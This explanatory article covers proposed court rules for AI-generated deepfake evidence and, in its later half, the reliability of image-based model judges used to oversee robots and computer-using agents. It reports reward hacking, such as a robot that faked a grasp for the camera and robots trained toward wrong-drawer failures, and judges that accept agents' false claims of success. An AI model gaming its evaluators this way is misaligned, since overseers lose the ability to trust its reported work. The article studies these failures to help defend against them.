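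Under this draft, the video in Amyda would probably still reach the jury, because the defence offered no evidence of fabrication. But the rule could change other cases. In an Eastern District of Virginia case, a witness's testimony was enough to admit a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. Such testimony would not ordinarily satisfy the draft's second step, because someone who recognises the people in a video may not be able to tell that it is fake. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake, and a dissenting judge objected that the majority was making the party offering a video prove every time that it was genuine. The draft would require that proof only after the challenger had made an initial showing.

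Supporters on the committee argue that deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to juries. They would rather have a judge examine them first, because judges can gain experience over many cases. They also note that even if the committee had published the draft in summer 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028.

Opponents reply that courts have always dealt with forgeries, that offering a fake is already a crime, and that there are too few cases to justify a special rule. The Justice Department worries that the rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force prosecutors to routinely hire experts. It also asks how a challenger could complete the first step if the best fakes are undetectable.

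Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the rules for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge. It includes missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts the picture. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight items describe what someone can see or hear in the recording. None concerns shadows or perspective, although proof that a supposedly unaltered photo violates the geometry of either would seem to be good evidence for a challenge.

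A detector's result might also satisfy the first step, which could hurt honest parties. If a judge accepted a figure like Hive's 96.9% for the authentic café video of Benjamin Netanyahu, the person who filmed it would have to prove it was authentic under the higher standard, and their testimony would usually not be enough. A judge should ask for the detector's false alarm rate on similar footage before letting its result shift the burden of proof.

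A model's verdict of "real" should count for very little in the second step. Suppose other evidence leaves the judge 45% sure that a picture is authentic, and the alternative is a fake from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A "real" verdict from the average model in Tan and colleagues' study should raise that to only about 46.5%, which is still below the 50% mark for "more likely than not."

The draft covers only generative AI. A staged scene would stay under the ordinary rule, and so would a composite made by hand in Photoshop, even if it were just as convincing. One committee member questioned this limit, and Furman asked whether the rule should cover every kind of fake. Capra replied that broadening it would disturb settled law, for example on social media evidence.

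On 15 October 2026, the committee met in Boston to hear from technical experts. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Anderson's prediction is a good reason not to write a rule that depends on detectors continuing to work, although some detectors still catch many current fakes. The committee hasn't approved the draft.

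### Other courts' rules

Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. Because the duty falls on lawyers, it doesn't help judges decide how much weight to give a detector's verdict, and it doesn't apply to people who represent themselves. Other states have considered following the federal drafts. The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2025), for example, lists a discussion of the state's own versions of Rules 707 and 901.

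Canada has relied on guidance instead of a new rule. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises non-binding advice to judges. The advice applies existing principles, including reliability, chain of custody and cross-examination, to the risks that someone passes off a fake as genuine or dismisses genuine evidence as fake. Under this guidance, judges should take deepfake claims seriously but not accept them just because the technology exists. In R. v. Medow (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body camera footage had been manipulated. Its reasoning was close to that in Amyda, though neither court had a special rule for AI.

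### Disputes too small for an expert

Most disputed photos will never reach a judge who applies Rule 702. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025), an article for court leaders, says that a digital forensics expert can cost a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting and several thousand for a whole project. Even an hourly consultation may cost more than the item in dispute, such as a set of torn sheets. Many small claims courts also relax the rules of evidence, so they may admit a chatbot's answer without anyone testing its reliability.

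Online shops and marketplaces face the same problem on a larger scale. Tan and colleagues cite reports in which platforms and their service centres said they couldn't tell whether the pictures customers sent with refund claims were AI-generated.

A shop could use a model to decide which claims to check, but shouldn't refuse a refund on its verdict alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refund photos are fake. A model that performed like the average one in Tan and colleagues' study would flag about 44 of the fakes. Since its false alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%, it might also flag up to 14 photos from honest customers. If all the fakes came from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, it would catch only about six, so most of its flags could be wrong.

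Asking every flagged customer to return the goods would cost little and treat honest customers fairly. This works for sheets but not for rotten fruit, so a grocer may have to rely on the customer's history or accept some fraud. The shop should also check some claims at random, because dishonest customers have little reason to stop if the model misses most fakes.

An insurer usually has more money at stake and can afford to send an adjuster to inspect the car. If it denies the claim based on its detector and the customer sues, it may have to defend the detector in court, whereas an adjuster who saw that the car had no dent can testify to that.

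### Combining people, models and records

Tan and colleagues propose that courts stop presuming that pictures are trustworthy and treat them as open to challenge. They recommend combining review by trained people, screening by multimodal models, and provenance records. They don't specify an order or say what to do when the checks disagree. A sensible procedure might start with the original file and any signed record or watermark, then use a model to screen the picture, and finally have a trained person examine it along with the rest of the evidence.

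Combining the verdicts of people and models can catch mistakes that only one group makes, but on 15.2% of the pictures in the study, most people and most models were both wrong. These pictures must all have been fakes that both groups accepted, because none of the four models ever rejected an authentic photo. The two groups disagreed on another 29.2%. If a court sent every disagreement to an expert, about 21% of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong (15.2 out of 70.8). That figure would be lower in a collection with a smaller share of fakes, since most of the pictures in the study were generated.

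In this study, people and models were always right when they agreed that a picture was generated, but they could easily be wrong when they agreed that it was real. A court could therefore treat agreement that a picture is generated as a strong reason to investigate, but it shouldn't end its inquiry because people and models agree that a picture is real.

The study also didn't test the trained reviewers that the proposal calls for. Its participants had no forensic training and didn't improve with practice. They were right 63.2% of the time on their first five pictures and 64.2% on their last five. Tan and colleagues suggest training people to distinguish ordinary flaws, such as the creases in a receipt, from signs of AI. This might reduce false alarms, but nobody has shown that it would help with fakes that look flawless.

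Provenance records could help with those fakes, but many honest people don't have them. A tenant who photographed a leak with an old phone and kept only the copy sent through a messaging app may have no signed record and no original file. If courts came to expect both, the tenant would be at a disadvantage against a landlord whose security cameras sign every frame.

The participants and models saw only the pictures, while a court can also hear from witnesses, order a party to hand over a phone, and ask a plumber whether there was a leak. Such evidence is the best hope for authenticating the 15.2% of pictures that, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, can't be authenticated by any method that relies on looking at the image.

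## Can pictures serve as evidence when overseeing AI systems?

People who oversee AI systems often use camera images or screenshots to check whether a system did what someone asked. The overseer usually runs the camera, so the picture's origin is rarely in doubt. The overseer still has to determine whether the task was done, for example whether the robot picked up the cup or the software agent booked the table.

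### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early failure of this kind. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train simulated robots without writing a formula for success. A person watched two short clips of a robot and chose the one closer to the goal. A neural network, which DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* calls the "reward predictor", learned to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to do whatever the predictor scored highly. About 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot a backflip.

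Another robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. Its reward was a prediction of which clip a person would prefer, and that person judged from a picture. An apparent grasp therefore received as much reward as a real one, and the robot didn't have to plan to deceive anyone.

This was possible with one camera because a single image doesn't fix distance, as in forced perspective. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a hand 10 centimetres wide looks 100 pixels wide at one metre and 111 pixels wide at 90 centimetres. A viewer would have to notice that 11-pixel difference to see that the hand is 10 centimetres short of the object. A second camera, one metre to the side, would show a gap of about 100 pixels. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help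 people judge depth.

### Models that judge finished work

Multimodal models now do much of this judging. To judge a robot, the model gets the instruction and some video frames. To judge a computer-using agent, which is an AI model that operates software by clicking and typing, it gets screenshots and usually a record of the agent's actions and reasoning. Developers use the verdicts to compare systems, select training examples and provide rewards. The most harmful error is a false pass, in which the judge accepts a failed attempt.

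*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 runs by computer-using agents. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time but passed 11% of the failed runs. On 284 especially hard runs, it passed 30% of the failures. The older GPT-4o passed 31% of all failed runs and 83% of the hard ones. Across all judges, two thirds of the errors were accepting an unfinished task.

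The judge's design matters a great deal. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report false-pass rates of at least 45% and 22% for two earlier judges of web tasks, and 1% to 8% for their own. Their judge first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also checks separately for things nobody asked for, such as a warranty added to the shopping basket. It runs on a newer model than the other two, which may explain part of the improvement.

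AI models that score videos of robots make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a test in which a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a video that ended with the monkey held above the towel. It gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on where the video comes from. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge whose balanced accuracy was 95.2% on a familiar type of robot but only 78.2% on videos from laboratories and robots it hadn't seen in training.

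### Why training is harder on a judge than a test is

In a test on a fixed set of fakes, the judge gives one verdict on each, and that verdict doesn't affect the next fake. But in training, the system makes many attempts and learns to repeat whatever the judge accepts.

If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects 50 failures in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the judge's false-pass rate would have to be about 0.1%.

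The problem is worst when the system rarely succeeds. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the judge passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures, it passes 19 successes and 49 failures, so 72% of the rewarded attempts are failures. If some of these failures share a behaviour, such as putting a hand in front of the object, training makes that behaviour more frequent, and the false-pass rate rises above 5%.

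Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, 2026) measured this effect with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer. They trained one version of the robot on scores from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos, and another on the simulator's measurement of whether the task was complete. Then they counted how often each version failed the task and opened the upper drawer instead.

| Reward used in training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
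|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% |

The Robometer training would have looked successful to anyone watching only the success rate. Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check, with an AUC of 0.85 for separating successes from failures, because most failures accomplished little and were easy to recognise. Its AUC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54, close to guessing.

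The mathematics of training explains why both outcomes grew. A common method rewards high scores but penalises the system for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each attempt by

e^(r/β),

where r is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and, by calculation from the overall average, about 0.18 for other failures. As an illustration, take β = 0.5 and give every attempt the average score of its group. The factors are then 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. After rescaling, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, at the expense of the other failures. A wrong-drawer failure doesn't have to outscore a success to become more common. It only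 has to outscore the average attempt.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measurement. In a second task, stacking a red cube on a block, training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in one of three arrangements.

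*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a case in which the judge's rewards rose during training but the agent never completed the task.

### Judges that share the system's blind spots

If two judges each pass 5% of failures and their errors are independent, both pass only 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of 50 failures gets past both is 12%. If the second judge instead passes half of the failures the first one passes, that chance rises to 72%. Multimodal models often err on the same pictures, and the judges in *OSReward* tended to misjudge the same runs. A majority vote among the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge.

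A judge may also make the same errors as the system it checks. In the live tests in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the agents and judges all ran on the same Gemini model. A model that mistakes an error message for a confirmation while doing a task might make the same mistake when judging it. A tester could measure this effect by comparing how often each judge wrongly passes agents built on its own model and agents built on other models.

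The agent's own account is another source of shared error. When Sun and colleagues hid the agent's reasoning and actions from the *OSReward* judges, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered only 5% to 7%, about as many as running the same judge twice with some randomness. The judges apparently relied more on what the agent had written than on what the screen showed, so they could easily accept an agent's mistaken claim that it had saved a file. But removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, because it contains useful information.

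A separately trained judge isn't necessarily independent either. OpenAI and Anthropic models labeled about a fifth of the training examples for Chen's judge, and most of those labels were assigned because two OpenAI models agreed. Any mistakes those two models share could have ended up in the judge's training data.

### Evidence the system doesn't control

A robot can block a camera by accident, and a camera on its wrist shows only what the wrist points at. Fixed cameras at several angles reduce this risk. For *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 videos of real robots and labelled whether each view showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the single views were not fully sufficient. Five of the AI judges tested could take each camera's view as a separate input, and all five did better with a poor main view plus views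 from two other cameras than with one good view alone.

None of the 27 judges in this study could report that the view needed to judge the result was missing. Most of the judges that compared two moments in a video still reported progress when no part of the task was visible. An overseer therefore has to check separately whether the camera captures the result, and a judge needs a way to answer "can't tell".

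The system in *VeriCUA* has such an option. It also treats the agent's statements as claims to check rather than as proof. If the agent reports that it saved a note, for example, the verifier can look for the file. The table compares the system's false-pass rate with those of a judge that sees only screenshots and a script that another model writes to inspect the computer.

| Tasks | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
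|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| Desktop software | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

Access to the computer's files isn't enough by itself, since the scripts had it too and did little better than the screenshot judge. One reason is that a script can check the wrong place if it was written without first inspecting the application. In a separate trial on phone apps, VeriCUA decided more cases when it could read files as well as the screen, but its false passes didn't fall. Some of VeriCUA's advantage probably comes from leaving runs undecided, because the table counts those as rejected. Someone still has to deal with these undecided runs, which make up 18% to 30% of the total.

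Direct physical measurements can be more reliable than pictures. A touch sensor in the 2017 robot's fingers would have registered no contact, and a position sensor on each drawer would have shown which one opened. But a sensor can verify only what it measures. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a program can use position data to compute an object's distance, but judging whether something is clean takes other evidence.

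Hand-written checks of a computer's state have a similar limitation. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited such checks and found no false passes, but two reviewers agreed that the checks had wrongly rejected 34 successful runs. In some of those runs, the agent had completed the task in a way the checks didn't cover.

### What people should check

People can find some of a judge's weaknesses before training starts. Luo and colleagues recommend having the untrained system make a few hundred attempts, labelling the outcomes and comparing the judge's scores. If attempts on the wrong object score higher than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make wrong-object attempts more common. Such predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they had made seven of them before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

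They also fixed the reward in simulation. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting position, rendered the pictures again and had Robometer score the new ones, so opening the upper drawer no longer earned extra reward. With this change, the success rate rose to 31.3% and wrong-drawer failures reached only 16.0%, almost the same as with the simulator's own measurement.

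Spot checks need to continue during training, because the mix of failures changes. They should concentrate on attempts the judge has accepted. If 30% of those are really failures, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one. If only 5% are, the chance is 64%. When the checks find failures, developers can retrain the judge on the system's latest attempts. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this, but still calls a judge's robustness under long training an unsolved problem.

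People need good evidence too. The person who labelled 200 public robot videos for Chen couldn't tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. More careful labelling takes a lot of time; the human review for *OSReward* took about 800 hours.

### Where a cheap judge is good enough

Chen's judge costs about $0.19 in computing time per 1,000 verdicts, so a developer can afford to check every attempt. It can also run continuously and apply the same instructions each time.

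Such judges can even be useful as training rewards. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained some computer-using agents on the verdicts of different judges and others on hand-written rules, then tested them on new tasks. Agents trained with the group's own judge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on average than those trained with the rules, even though the rules also scored the test. Agents trained with an older judge, CUAJudge, did 1.7 points worse than those trained with the rules. A good model judge can therefore replace rules in some settings, particularly for tasks such as drawing a picture, where no rule can list every acceptable result.

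A judge doesn't need to be as reliable to sort finished attempts as it does to guide training. Liang and colleagues found that the 10% of robot runs that GPT-6.1 Sol rated highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random 10%. A developer could use this ranking to choose which runs to review or keep as examples, even though the model often missed setbacks during a run.

Monitoring a robot that is no longer learning is also less demanding. Suppose it does 1,000 tasks a day and fails at 50. A judge with a 5% false-pass rate would catch 47 or 48 of the failures on an average day. The judge would still miss at least one on 92% of days, but the robot wouldn't learn to repeat the missed failures.
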